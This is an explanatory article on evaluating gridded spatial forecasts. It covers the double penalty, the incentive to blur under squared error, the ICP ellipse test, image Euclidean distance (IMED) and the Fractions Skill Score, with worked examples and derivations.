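# Evaluating spatial forecasts on grids: distance-based and neighbourhood metrics and their pitfalls

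## Why comparing forecasts cell by cell misleads

Spatial forecast verification means judging forecast maps by comparing them with what happened. A spatial forecast gives a value or a probability for every cell of a grid, such as millimetres of rain tomorrow, the chance of a strong earthquake this year, or deaths in armed conflict next month. Meteorologists developed most of the methods, but anyone who forecasts on a map faces the same difficulties.

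The obvious way to evaluate a gridded forecast is to compare each forecast value with the observed value in the same cell. The problems with this method became hard to ignore as weather models moved to finer grids. Haiden and Lledó (2023), in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, describe them at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), where a finer grid can make simulated rain and wind more realistic but worsen their scores on traditional accuracy measures.

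### Fields, events and scores

A field is a set of values, one for each cell of a grid. Many users care less about the exact value than about whether it exceeds some level, such as 10 mm of rain in a day. Forecasters therefore often choose a threshold and call any value above it an event. Thresholding turns a field into a binary field of ones and zeros. Comparing the forecast with the observations then puts each cell into one of four groups. A hit has an event in both, a miss only in the observations, a false alarm only in the forecast, and a correct negative in neither.

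Most scores for binary fields are ratios of these counts. A common one is the critical success index (CSI):

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

It runs from 0 to 1 and leaves out the correct negatives, which would otherwise dominate the score when the event is rare. The base rate is the share of cells, or of cases, in which the event occurred. The frequency bias is the number of forecast event cells divided by the number of observed event cells, so a frequency bias of 2 means that the forecast event covers twice the observed area.

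For fields of amounts the usual measure is the mean squared error (MSE), the average over all cells of (forecast − observed)². Its square root, the RMSE, has the same unit as the forecast. Skill is improvement over a stated reference forecast, such as a random one or a climatological one (the long-term average for the place and season):

skill = 1 − MSE of the forecast / MSE of the reference

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the reference has 0, and a worse one has negative skill.

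Hedging means issuing a forecast that differs from what one believes because one expects it to score better. For example, a forecaster may believe that a storm is coming but leave it off the map because an empty map loses fewer points.

A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief. For scores where lower is better, *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) defines this as E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every forecast distribution F when the outcome Y follows the distribution G.

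### The double penalty

In a simple example, rain falls in a 3 by 3 block at the left edge of a 10 by 10 grid, with the value 1 in each of the block's nine cells and 0 everywhere else. A forecast has a block of the right size and amount, but four cells too far to the right. The nine cells where it rained are misses and add 9 to the summed squared error. The nine cells where the forecast had rain are false alarms and add another 9, for a total of 18. A forecast of no rain misses the same nine cells but raises no false alarms, so its error is 9, half that of the displaced forecast.

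This is the double penalty. One displaced event counts as two errors, a miss where it happened and a false alarm where the forecast placed it. Other shifts of the same block give the following scores.

| Forecast | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Summed squared error | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shifted 1 cell | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Shifted 2 cells | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0.20 |
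| Shifted 4 cells | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Shifted 7 cells | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Empty | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Once the two blocks stop overlapping, neither the squared error nor CSI depends on the distance between them, so a shift of four cells scores the same as a shift of seven. At a shift of only two cells, a third of the forecast block is still in the right place, but an empty map already has a lower squared error. If A is the sum of the squared observed values, an exact copy of the event in the wrong place has an error of 2 × (A − overlap), while the empty forecast has an error of A. The copy therefore has the lower error only if more than half of it overlaps the real event. CSI does not rank the empty map above the displaced block, but it gives both the same score when the blocks don't overlap.

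Lledó, Haiden and colleagues, in *Scale-dependent verification of precipitation and cloudiness at ECMWF*, give the same factor of two and point out that people would rank the two forecasts the other way round, especially when the displacement is small. People who issue warnings already look at a cell's surroundings rather than reading the map cell by cell.

Smooth events behave in much the same way as hard-edged blocks. Skok and Pic (2026), in *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields*, used a line of 101 points where the observed value is about 50, except for a bell-shaped rise of 20 with a standard deviation of 10 points. They scored probability forecasts, whose squared error depends only on the mean at each point. The MSE was 0.19 for a forecast with the rise in the right place, 109.52 with the rise 25 points off, and 135.01 with it 50 points off. A forecast with no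 rise had an MSE of 65.07. A forecast with a dip instead of a rise, 50 points off, had an MSE of 135.21, almost the same as for a rise at that distance.

In the same test, the forecast without an event scored the same as the displaced one at a shift of about 15 points, both on squared error and on two probabilistic scores. Skok and Pic do not settle what determines this distance. For squared error, the half-overlap rule gives a good approximation. Two identical bell curves of width σ at a distance s overlap by a fraction exp(−s²/4σ²), which falls to one half at s ≈ 1.67σ, or just under 17 points here. A smaller shift is therefore enough to remove the displaced forecast's advantage when the event is narrow, which is why the problem grew as models began to resolve individual storms. *Spatial verification of global precipitation forecasts* (2024) notes that in forecasts many days ahead, whole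 cyclones and fronts can be far out of place, and the double penalty then applies to them too.

According to *Can we integrate spatial verification methods into neural-network loss functions* (2022), scoring pixel by pixel encourages a model not to predict spatially rare events at all. It also encourages the model to avoid sharp gradients, even where the observations have them, because a predicted sharp edge will rarely be in exactly the right cell.

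### Why squared error rewards blur

Leaving the storm off the map is the crudest escape from the double penalty. Toning it down usually pays better, and a little algebra shows by how much. Write s_f and s_o for the standard deviations of the forecast and the observed values over the grid, and r for the correlation between them. Expanding the square gives

MSE = (mean of forecast − mean of observations)² + s_f² + s_o² − 2r·s_f·s_o

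Suppose that the two means are equal, so that the first term vanishes:

MSE = s_f² + s_o² − 2r·s_f·s_o

With r and s_o fixed, the derivative of the error with respect to s_f is 2s_f − 2r·s_o. This is zero at s_f = r·s_o, and because the second derivative is positive, the error has its minimum there, s_o²(1 − r²). Unless the correlation is perfect, the forecast with the lowest error therefore varies less than the observations. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect Forecast Error*, derives the same optimum for a skill score built on squared error, and adds that when the correlation is negative, the best choice is s_f = 0, a flat field.

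With s_o = 1 and r = 0.5, a forecast with full, realistic variability has an error of 1.00. Halve its variability and the error falls to 0.75. Flatten it entirely and the error is 1.00 again, so at this correlation a realistic map and a featureless one score the same. The balance shifts with the correlation:

| Correlation r | Full variability (s_f = 1) | Best variability (s_f = r) | Flat (s_f = 0) |
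|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

When the correlation between forecast and observations is 0.9, damping the forecast hardly improves its score. Below 0.5, a realistic forecast scores worse than a flat one, and forecasts of heavy local rain often have correlations that low.

The block of rain on the 10 by 10 grid fits the formula. Both fields have a mean of 0.09 and a variance of 0.0819, and the correlation between the observed block and the block four cells away is about −0.10. The formula gives 0.0819 + 0.0819 + 0.0162 = 0.18 per cell, or 18 over the 100 cells, which matches the total found earlier. A flat forecast of 0.09 in every cell has a summed error of 8.19, lower than even the empty map's 9.

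The derivation keeps r fixed, but in practice averaging neighbouring cells lowers s_f and also tends to raise r, because misplaced detail cancels out. A forecaster who blurs a map may therefore gain more than the formula suggests. Antonio accepts that mean, spread and correlation will often change together, but varies them one at a time because there is no reliable theory of how they do so.

Pic and colleagues class squared error as a proper score, but one that depends only on the mean of the forecast distribution. Suppose a forecaster thinks the block of rain is equally likely to fall at the left edge or four cells to the right. Forecasting one of these blocks gives an error of 0 half the time and 18 the other half, or 9 on average. Forecasting 0.5 in all eighteen candidate cells gives an error of 4.5 in either case. The smeared map also shows how much rain the forecaster actually expects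 in each cell, so it isn't hedging.

Squared error misleads when a forecast map is meant to show one possible state of the weather, because a map with half a storm in each of two places can score well even though no real day looks like that. It is therefore the wrong measure of whether a model produces storms of the right size and strength. Lledó and colleagues warn that modellers who rely on RMSE may be tempted to tune their models towards too little variability. For the same reason, learned weather models become too smooth when their developers train them on squared error.

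### The ellipse test

In the 2000s meteorologists proposed many new scores to get round these problems, mostly independently of one another. The Spatial Forecast Verification Methods Intercomparison Project (ICP) began in 2007 to sort them. Part of its purpose was to agree on a common set of test cases so that people could compare results across methods, according to *ICP and MesoVICT*, the project page of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR).

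The simplest cases are ellipses of rain with a heavier core, on a grid of 601 by 501 cells about 4 km wide. One observed ellipse is compared with five forecasts, named geom001 to geom005, each with a deliberate error. *Spatial Forecast Verification Methods Inter-Comparison*, the documentation of the data in a software package, lists the displacements, which are all to the right. *The Spatial Verification Method Intercomparison Project*, by Ahijevych, Gilleland and colleagues, gives the traditional scores. In the table, accuracy is the share of all cells, with or without rain, that the forecast got right. The Hanssen-Kuipers score is the share of observed event cells that the forecast caught, minus the share of event-free cells with a false alarm.

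| Forecast | Shift in cells | Other error | Frequency bias | CSI | Hanssen-Kuipers | Correlation | RMSE (mm) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| geom001 | 50 | none | 1.000 | 0 | −0.027 | −0.024 | 3.514 | 0.948 |
| geom002 | 200 | none | 1.000 | 0 | −0.027 | −0.024 | 3.514 | 0.948 |
| geom003 | 125 | stretched sideways, 4 times too large | 4.018 | 0 | −0.107 | −0.050 | 5.572 | 0.870 |
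| geom004 | 125 | 4 times too wide, a quarter of the height | 1.000 | 0 | −0.027 | −0.024 | 3.514 | 0.948 |
| geom005 | 125 | stretched sideways, 8 times too large | 8.034 | 0.107 | 0.685 | 0.203 | 6.875 | 0.811 |

Three different forecasts have identical cell-by-cell scores. The first is an ellipse of the right shape but about 200 km out of place, the second is the same ellipse about 800 km out of place, and the third is both misplaced and the wrong shape. A modeller couldn't tell from these scores which forecast is best.

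Geom005, the ellipse with eight times the proper area, scores best on CSI, Hanssen-Kuipers and correlation. It also scores best on the Gilbert and Heidke skill scores, which correct for hits that a forecast would get by chance. Geom005 is so large that it is the only one of the five forecasts that overlaps the observed ellipse. It catches 88 per cent of the observed event cells, but 89 per cent of its own event cells are false alarms. Gilleland and Brown write in *Spatial forecast verification inter-comparison project (ICP)*, a set of slides from the planning of the project, that traditional verification picks out the "worst" forecast as the "best".

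That verdict needs two qualifications. First, the traditional scores do not all agree. The statement in the data's documentation that geom005 comes out on top holds only for scores that reward overlap, and geom005 ranks last on RMSE and accuracy. Second, RMSE and accuracy have their own weakness, because an empty forecast would beat all five ellipses on both. Half of the squared error of geom001 comes from the observed ellipse and half from the forecast one, so an empty map would have an RMSE of 3.514/√2, or about 2.48 mm. Its accuracy would be about 0.974.

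Ahijevych and colleagues concede that a hydrologist might prefer geom005, presumably because it is the only forecast with rain over the area where rain fell. They advise reporting the frequency bias next to CSI, since a forecaster can easily raise CSI by forecasting too much.

The project also asked a workshop panel of 26 scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, three unlabelled models' forecasts for nine real cases of rain over the United States in spring 2005. One model had a negative Gilbert skill score at a threshold of 6 mm on both 1 June and 4 June, which suggests no skill on either day, but the panel rated its 1 June forecast clearly higher. That forecast had captured a long, curved band of storms from North Dakota to Texas, whereas the 4 June forecast had a conspicuous band of rain over Missouri and Arkansas that did not occur. The journal version, *Application of spatial verification methods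 to idealized and NWP-gridded precipitation forecasts* (2009), reports that the traditional scores did not agree with the panel on the real cases. The panel's ratings are an imperfect standard, however, because the organisers did not tell its members which users to have in mind or what counts as a good forecast, and several members said afterwards that they had needed more guidance. A second phase of the project, MesoVICT, turned to mountainous terrain, and its participants later added a larger set of geometric test fields.

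### The families of spatial methods

The ICP sorted the new methods into four families, and meteorologists have since added distance measures as a fifth. Neighbourhood methods check whether the event covered a similar share of the cells around a place in the forecast and in reality. Scale separation shows at which sizes of pattern the forecast goes wrong. Distance measures show how far the forecast event areas lie from the observed ones. Feature-based methods identify objects such as storms, match forecast objects to observed ones, and compare them. Field deformation measures how far one would have to shift and stretch the forecast map to turn it into the observed map. The families overlap. In *Examining Entropic Unbalanced Optimal Transport and Sinkhorn Divergences for Spatial Forecast Verification*, Francis, Cotter and Mittermaier (2024) use the most efficient way of moving rain from one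 map to the other, and find that their method belongs to several families.

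## Euclidean distance between grids, plain and spatially weighted

The simplest way to make a score tolerate displacement is to keep the squared error and change how it combines the cells. It helps to treat each map as a list of numbers. A grid of N cells becomes a vector with N entries, f for the forecast and o for the observations. The plain Euclidean distance between the maps is the length of the difference between the two vectors:

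d(f, o) = √( Σ (f_i − o_i)² )

The plain Euclidean distance between two grids is their RMSE multiplied by √N, where N is the number of grid cells, so on a given grid the two metrics always rank forecasts in the same order. For binary fields, the distance is √(misses + false alarms).

Nothing in the formula depends on where a cell lies. If someone cuts both maps into cells and rearranges the two sets in the same way, the sum has the same terms in a different order. In matrix form, a rearrangement is a permutation matrix P with PᵀP = I, so

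|Pf − Po|² = (f − o)ᵀPᵀP(f − o) = |f − o|²

*Evaluation of Performance Measures for Qualifying Flood Models with Satellite Observations* (2024) lists the Euclidean distance among geometric measures for flood maps. On maps of flooded and dry pixels, however, this distance depends only on the number of mismatched pixels, while others in the list use the coordinates of the flooded pixels.

Euclidean distance ignores where grid cells lie relative to each other, which matters when modellers use it to estimate a model's parameters. *Computer model calibration based on image warping metrics* (2018) tested this on a toy image of a single crack in sea ice. With the Euclidean distance, the probability curve for the parameter was very flat, so the observation hardly narrowed down its value. A distance based on how far one image must be warped to match the other gave a curve that peaked near the true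 value. The difference probably arises because thin cracks rarely overlap, so almost every wrong position has the same Euclidean distance.

For wider features, the distance rises more gradually as the shift grows. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical treatment of AI weather prediction, shows that shifting a wave of amplitude A with ℓ crests around the globe by an angle Δθ gives a mean squared error of A²[1 − cos(ℓΔθ)]. For small shifts this grows with ℓ², and the paper concludes that a 50 km shift produces 1,600 times the mean squared error for a storm system with ℓ = 200 as for a planetary wave with ℓ = 5. The full formula gives about 1,300, because 50 km is a quarter of the shorter wavelength.

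The paper also states that leaving the wave out becomes the better choice once its position is uncertain by about half a wavelength. But the limit from the paper's own formula is one sixth of a wavelength, or about 33 km for the storm system and 1,300 km for the planetary wave. A flat forecast has an error of A²/2, and the displaced wave reaches this value when cos(ℓΔθ) = 1/2. At half a wavelength, the displaced wave has four times the error of the flat forecast.

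### Weights on single cells

Forecasters often give some cells more weight than others:

d² = Σ w_i (f_i − o_i)²

The weights usually account for differences in cell area. On a regular latitude-longitude grid, cells get narrower towards the poles, so an unweighted sum would give the polar regions too much influence. *One2N* (2026), on an AI model of the Earth system, uses the standard correction, w_i = cos φ_i / Σ cos φ_j, where φ is the latitude. A cell at 60° then counts half as much as one at the equator.

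Cosine weights are correct only for that type of grid. ECMWF's forecasting model uses an irregular grid, with cells that cover 61 km² at the equator, 93 km² at 75° latitude and 18 km² close to the poles (Skok and Kosovelj, 2024, *Smoothing and Spatial Verification of Global Fields*). Cosine weights would give a cell at 75° about a quarter of the weight of an equatorial cell, even though its area is about 50% larger.

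The weights could also represent population or the value of crops. None of these choices adds any tolerance for displacement. A displaced event adds the weights of two cells to the squared distance, the one where it happened and the one where it was forecast, however far apart they are. If a city cell has weight 10 and each rural cell has weight 1, a storm forecast over the city that hits a rural cell instead gives a squared distance of 11, whether that cell is next to the city or far away. A forecast of no storm would have scored 1. Weighting by importance can therefore make the double penalty worse around the places that matter most.

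### Weights on pairs of cells

To tolerate displacement, a distance needs weights that link one cell to another. In 2005 Wang, Zhang and Feng proposed such a distance for image recognition, the Image Euclidean Distance (IMED):

d² = (f − o)ᵀG(f − o) = Σ_i Σ_j g_ij (f_i − o_i)(f_j − o_j)

g_ij = (1/2πσ²) exp(−r_ij²/2σ²)

Here r_ij is the distance between cells i and j, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with that distance. If G has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the formula gives the plain Euclidean distance. Other values on the diagonal, still with zeros elsewhere, weight each cell individually.

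The tolerance comes from the terms that multiply the errors of two different cells. In a binary field, a false alarm is an error of +1 and a miss is an error of −1. Their product is negative, so a false alarm close to a miss lowers the total. Two neighbouring misses have a positive product, so a solid block of misses raises the total more than the same number scattered over the map.

Weights that fall with distance do not always give a valid measure. For example, if each cell has weight 1 with itself and its immediate neighbours and 0 with all others, the squared distance can be negative. In a row of three cells with a miss between two false alarms, the errors are 1, −1 and 1. Their squares add up to 3 and the products of neighbouring errors, counting each pair twice, add up to −4, so the squared distance is −1. Sun, Feng and Wang (2015), in *On the translation-invariance of image distance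 metric*, rule this out by requiring that the Fourier transform of the weights, which breaks them down into waves of different lengths, is not negative at any wavelength. Gaussian weights meet this condition.

### The same distance through smoothing

When the weights are valid, there is a matrix H with HᵀH = G, and

d² = (f − o)ᵀHᵀH(f − o) = |Hf − Ho|²

Wang, Zhang and Feng already knew that IMED equals the plain distance between transformed images, but their transform varied across the image. Sun, Feng and Wang (2009), in *Learning IMED via Shift-Invariant Transformation*, proved that the same filter can be used everywhere. For IMED this filter is Gaussian smoothing. Smoothing twice with width s equals smoothing once with width s√2, so weights of width σ correspond to smoothing each map with width σ/√2. The match is exact away from the edges of the grid, and at the edges too if one pads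 the maps with zeros and includes the smoothed values that fall outside the original grid.

IMED is therefore the Euclidean distance between two blurred maps, and can be computed with far less work than the double sum would take. For images of 98,304 pixels, the original transform matrix would fill 36 GiB of memory, and on ECMWF's grid of 6.5 million cells, G would have some 42 trillion entries. With σ = 1, Sun and colleagues replaced the transform matrix with a window of 5 by 5 weights, which introduced an error of about 1 per cent.

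Even smoothing is slow on a globe, where the cells are unevenly spaced. By the direct method, Skok and Kosovelj needed about 11 hours on a single processor thread to smooth one rain field over a radius of 1,000 km, and they developed faster algorithms for this reason. They also weight each value by the area of its cell:

smoothed value = Σ f_j a_j / Σ a_j

where a_j is the area of cell j and the sums cover all cells within the radius. Smoothing that ignores the areas can change the total amount of rain on the map. A global score of this type therefore needs area weights twice, once in the smoothing and again in the sum of squared differences. The Fractions Skill Score is a normalised version of such a distance, between binary fields smoothed with a flat window.

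Smoothing only the forecast can improve its score, which is different from smoothing both maps as part of the scoring method. *A Machine Learning Outlook* (2023) gives an example from Storm Darcy in February 2021. Blurring a five-day forecast of water vapour from the US model GFS lowered its RMSE by 0.1 kg/m², while a trained correction lowered it by 0.28 kg/m².

IMED does not remove this incentive to blur. If Y is the uncertain outcome, then

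E|H(f − Y)|² = |H(f − E[Y])|² + a term that does not depend on f

so the average of the possible outcomes has the lowest expected score whatever the value of σ, just as it does under plain squared error.

### How near a near miss has to be

Suppose a single cell has an event of size 1 and the forecast puts it d cells away. The error is −1 in one cell and +1 in the other, and 0 everywhere else. The double sum has four terms left:

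g(0) + g(0) − 2g(d) = 2g(0) · (1 − exp(−d²/2σ²))

An empty forecast leaves only one error and scores g(0). Relative to the empty forecast, the displaced one therefore has a squared distance of

2(1 − exp(−d²/2σ²))

This equals 1 when the exponential is one half, at d = σ√(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18σ. A near miss scores better than an empty forecast only if d is smaller than this. The table gives values for σ = 2, where the limit is about 2.4 cells, and includes the 3 by 3 block of rain from the earlier example. An empty forecast scores 1 in every column.

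| Displacement in cells | Single cell, plain | Single cell, σ = 2 | 3 by 3 block, plain | 3 by 3 block, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With spatial weighting, the forecast block scores better than the empty map at a displacement of two cells, which it did not do under the plain distance. At four cells it still scores worse.

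Even without smoothing, a forecast that puts a larger event slightly out of place can beat a forecast with no event, because the displaced copy overlaps the original. For a bell-shaped event of width τ, the displacement limit is 1.18 × √(σ² + 2τ²). Without smoothing this is 1.67τ, which matches the half-overlap rule for plain squared error. In Skok and Pic's test, where the bell had a width of 10 points, σ would have to be at least about 16 points for a forecast with the bell 25 points out of place to beat one with no bell.

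The formula also shows that a σ much smaller than the event has almost no effect on the distance, which fits the most thorough test of IMED on geophysical fields. Mattern, Fennel and Dowd (2010), in *Introduction and Assessment of Measures for Quantitative Model-Data Comparison Using Satellite Images*, compared eight measures on satellite and model images of the ocean, and set σ to one cell. In one test they compared a satellite image with two made-up model images, one with a feature, such as an eddy, in the wrong place and one without the feature. They wanted the image with the misplaced feature to be rated closer to the satellite image, but IMED, much like RMSE, gave the smaller distance to the image without it. This result is only weak evidence about how IMED behaves with a wider σ.

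IMED did well when Mattern and colleagues shifted or rotated whole images, and it stayed reliable when they added noise, but RMSE was just as good in these tests. The IMED distance fell as clouds hid more of the satellite image, so a forecast could score better just because the day was cloudier. This happened because their version drops every pair of cells that includes a missing value but divides by the number of valid cells, which falls more slowly than the number of pairs. The formula for the weights also needs checking before reuse. As printed, it subtracts a cell's column number from its own row number instead of comparing the positions of two cells, which is presumably a misprint.

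A narrow σ made equally little difference in face recognition. With σ = 1, Sun and colleagues correctly identified 60.90 per cent of the faces in one collection, against 60.88 per cent with the plain distance. In a second collection both distances scored 71.41 per cent, and in a third IMED was slightly worse. A filter fitted to training images did better in all three, with 73.92 per cent in the first. The form of the weights matters, but forecasters have no equivalent labelled data from which to learn it.

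### Saturation and lost detail

Beyond about 3σ the exponential is close to zero, so IMED, like the plain distance, barely changes with further displacement. With σ = 2, displacements of 10 and 100 cells both score 2.00.

A small event can be out of place by only 1.18σ before it scores worse than an empty map. A wider σ raises this limit but removes detail. IMED multiplies the squared error in a wave of length λ by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²), a weight that falls to one half at λ ≈ 5.3σ. With σ = 2, waves 16 cells long keep 73 per cent of their weight and waves four cells long keep 0.7 per cent. Tolerating a given displacement of a small event therefore means giving less than half weight to all patterns with a wavelength under about 4.5 times that displacement. In the ellipse test the smallest displacement was 50 cells, or 200 km. Tolerating that much for a small event would take a σ of more than 42 cells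 and give less than half weight to every pattern with a wavelength under about 900 km. The Earth Mover's Distance avoids this trade-off because it measures how far the forecast amounts must move to match the observations, so it keeps growing with displacement.

Some smoothing windows erase a pattern completely. If a long row of cells has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, averaging each cell with its neighbour on the right turns every value into one half. A forecast of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on is wrong in every cell, but the same averaging also turns it into one half everywhere, so the distance between the two smoothed rows is zero. A uniform forecast of one half also gets a distance of zero. A flat window of w cells turns any pattern that repeats every w cells into a uniform field. Gaussian smoothing never removes a pattern entirely, so IMED is zero only for identical maps, but for very fine patterns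 the remaining difference can be too small to matter.

IMED also sums errors over the whole map, which can hide a local failure. Heim and Avery (2019), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in Chaotic Time Series*, trained a neural network with IMED to predict the simulated height of the sea surface near Japan. They wanted to detect when the Kuroshio current switches between its two paths, reasoning that predictions should fail when the ocean behaves unusually. The error rose during the switch, but not enough to cross their threshold, because the predictions for the rest of the map were still good. They detected the switch only after going back to the errors of individual cells, which lack IMED's tolerance for displacement.

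The same study shows that IMED can reflect little of a map's realism. By this score, the network's predictions were only slightly better than repeating the average yearly cycle, and only up to about 200 days ahead. Heim and Avery still judged the predictions much more realistic, because they looked like possible continuations of the currents, while the yearly cycle just repeated the same fluctuation.

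### Errors in the amount

Smoothing spreads an event out but does not correct its size. If a forecast puts c times the observed amount at a distance d, its squared distance relative to an empty map is

1 + c² − 2cρ, with ρ = exp(−d²/2σ²)

A forecast with twice the right amount in the right place has c = 2 and ρ = 1, and scores 1, the same as an empty map. For a displaced event, c = ρ gives the best score, so understating the event still improves the result. With σ = 2 and a displacement of two cells, reducing the forecast from the full amount to 61 per cent of it lowers the score from 0.79 to 0.63.

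Smoothing also gives more relative weight to a small error spread over the whole map. It leaves a uniform error unchanged except at the edges, but divides the squared error of an isolated cell by 2πσ², or about 25 for σ = 2. A model with slightly too much drizzle everywhere can therefore score worse than one that puts its storms in the wrong places, even if the plain distance would rank them the other way round. Rescaling both maps to the same total removes this effect but also hides the error in the total, which then has to be measured separately.

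### Choosing the width

A forecast that misplaces a small event by three cells scores 1.35 with σ = 2, which is worse than an empty map, and 0.79 with σ = 3, which is better than the empty map. Anyone who chooses σ after seeing the results can therefore choose which forecast ranks higher.

In *An observationally constrained probabilistic trigger for organized deep convection*, Muetzelfeldt, Plant and colleagues (2026) compared tropical rain forecasts from a standard weather model with those from two versions that add the heating from large storm systems, one of which switches this heating on partly at random. They smoothed the forecast and observed rain with Gaussian windows of 0, 2 and 4 grid spacings, on a grid of about 75 km, and calculated the RMSE. They preferred this to the Fractions Skill Score because their grid cells are not square.

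Both new versions had a lower error than the standard model at all three widths. Muetzelfeldt and colleagues suspect that the new versions produce smoother rain, which alone would lower the unsmoothed error. Smoother rain is less likely to be the whole explanation because the new versions still have a lower error after smoothing, but it remains possible because blur also lowers the smoothed error.

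A second result, how well each ensemble's spread (the differences between its forecasts) matched its error, did depend on the smoothing width. In a good ensemble, the two should be about equal. Without smoothing, the version with the random trigger matched them almost exactly, and the standard model had too much spread. With smoothing at either width, the standard model had the best match. The error also appeared to level off after about two days without smoothing, but with smoothing it was still rising on day ten.

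Muetzelfeldt and colleagues published results for all three widths, so readers can see which conclusions depend on the choice. A study that needs a single width can fix σ in advance based on how the forecast will be used. For example, if a warning service prefers a forecast that misplaces a small storm by 20 km to one that shows no storm, σ must be at least 17 km. The width should be set in kilometres rather than cells, because a σ of two cells is 20 km on a 10 km grid but only 4 km on a 2 km grid, which makes the test much stricter.

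## Neighbourhood scores and the Fractions Skill Score

Forecasters can calculate a score at many smoothing widths to see how much displacement they must allow before a forecast scores well. The best-known score of this type is the Fractions Skill Score (FSS), which Roberts and Lean described in 2008 in *Scale-Selective Verification of Rainfall Accumulations from High-Resolution Forecasts of Convective Events*. They worked at the UK Met Office and wanted to know whether a model with a 1 km grid predicted storms better than one with a 12 km grid, or only produced more realistic-looking rain.

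### How to calculate the FSS

The calculation starts with a forecast and observations on the same grid and a threshold that turns both into binary fields. The threshold can be an amount, such as 4 mm of rain, or a percentile calculated separately for each field so that both have the same number of event cells. A 95th percentile threshold selects the wettest 5 per cent of cells in each field, so the location of the heaviest rain matters but its amount does not.

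The next step is to centre a window of w by w cells on each cell and calculate the fraction of cells in the window that have the event. This gives fields of forecast fractions, f, and observed fractions, o. In an illustration by Roberts and Lean, the radar shows rain in the central cell and the forecast does not, but both have six event cells within the 5 by 5 window. Both fractions are 6/25, so the forecast counts as correct at this width.

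The score then compares the two fields of fractions over the whole grid:

FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / (Σf² + Σo²)

The denominator is the largest squared error that these fractions could give, which occurs when they don't overlap at all. The FSS is therefore 0 if no window contains both a forecast and an observed event, and 1 if the fractions match everywhere. Expanding the square gives an equivalent formula:

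FSS = 2Σfo / (Σf² + Σo²)

At w = 1 there is no neighbourhood, so every fraction is 0 or 1 and the FSS reduces to 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). This equals 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI), where CSI is the critical success index, so the two scores rank forecasts in the same order.

Repeating the calculation for other widths and thresholds gives a set of curves. *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score* (Antonio and Aitchison, 2023) says that researchers usually combine many days by summing the numerators and denominators separately, then dividing. One reason is that a day with no event in either field has an undefined score of 0/0. The method also gives more weight to days with widespread rain. If a wet day has an FSS of 0.8 and a denominator of 100, and a drier day has an FSS of 0.2 and a denominator of 10, the combined score is about 0.75, whereas the two scores average 0.5.

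### One event in the wrong place

Suppose the event occurs in a single cell and the forecast puts it d cells to the side. Each event contributes a fraction of 1/w² to the w² cells whose windows contain it. These cells form two squares, which overlap in w(w − d) cells if w is greater than d. The factor 1/w⁴ cancels, which leaves

FSS = 2w(w − d) / 2w² = 1 − d/w

If w is no greater than d, the FSS is 0. If the forecast is off by d_x cells horizontally and d_y cells vertically, the overlap is (w − d_x)(w − d_y) cells and the score is (1 − d_x/w)(1 − d_y/w). The table gives values for displacements of four cells and includes the 3 by 3 block of rain from the earlier examples.

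| Width w | Single cell, 4 to the side | Single cell, 4 to the side and 4 down | 3 by 3 block, 4 to the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 17 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

### Estimating displacement

Because 1 − d/w equals 0.5 when w = 2d, the displacement can be estimated as half the width at which the FSS reaches 0.5. Roberts and Lean found this relation by shifting a one-cell-wide band of rain by 1, 3, 11 and 21 cells. *A new method for the characterisation and verification of local spatial predictability* (Dey, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) reports that Gregor Skok proved it in 2015 for simple shapes in an infinite domain.

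The method gave plausible results for real storms. On 27 April 2004, all of Roberts and Lean's models put the rain in the wrong place. With a 95th percentile threshold, the 1 km model passed a target FSS slightly above 0.5 at a neighbourhood width of about 180 km. The 12 km model, which had some rain further east, passed it at 160 km. These widths suggest displacements of roughly 90 and 80 km, whether or not passing the target also shows skill. On 3 August 2004, when the forecasts looked good, the widths were about 15 km for the 1 km model and 40 km for the 12 km model. Over all 40 forecasts, they were 65 km for the 1 km model and 84 km for the 12 km model. The 1 km model therefore located heavy rain better on average, though not on every day.

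The relation is exact only for small events displaced along the rows or columns of the grid, far from its edges. A square window reaches further along its diagonal than along its sides, so the direction of the displacement affects the score. Skok, in *Analysis of Fraction Skill Score properties for a displaced rainy grid point*, found that the FSS at w = 2d can be as low as 0.42 for a diagonal displacement. The product formula gives the same value and shows that the score reaches 0.5 only at w = 2.41d, so the method overestimates a diagonal displacement by about 21 per cent. With a round window of radius r, the score of a small event reaches 0.5 at a displacement of 0.808r in every direction.

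Large events cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. If the 3 by 3 block is two cells out of place, the FSS is 0.33 at w = 1 and 0.53 at w = 3, which gives an estimate of about 1.4 cells. If the block is one cell out of place, the score is 0.67 at w = 1 and never crosses 0.5, so there is no estimate. The estimate can be too low even when the events do not overlap. For two large squares side by side, it is about 17 per cent less than the distance between their centres.

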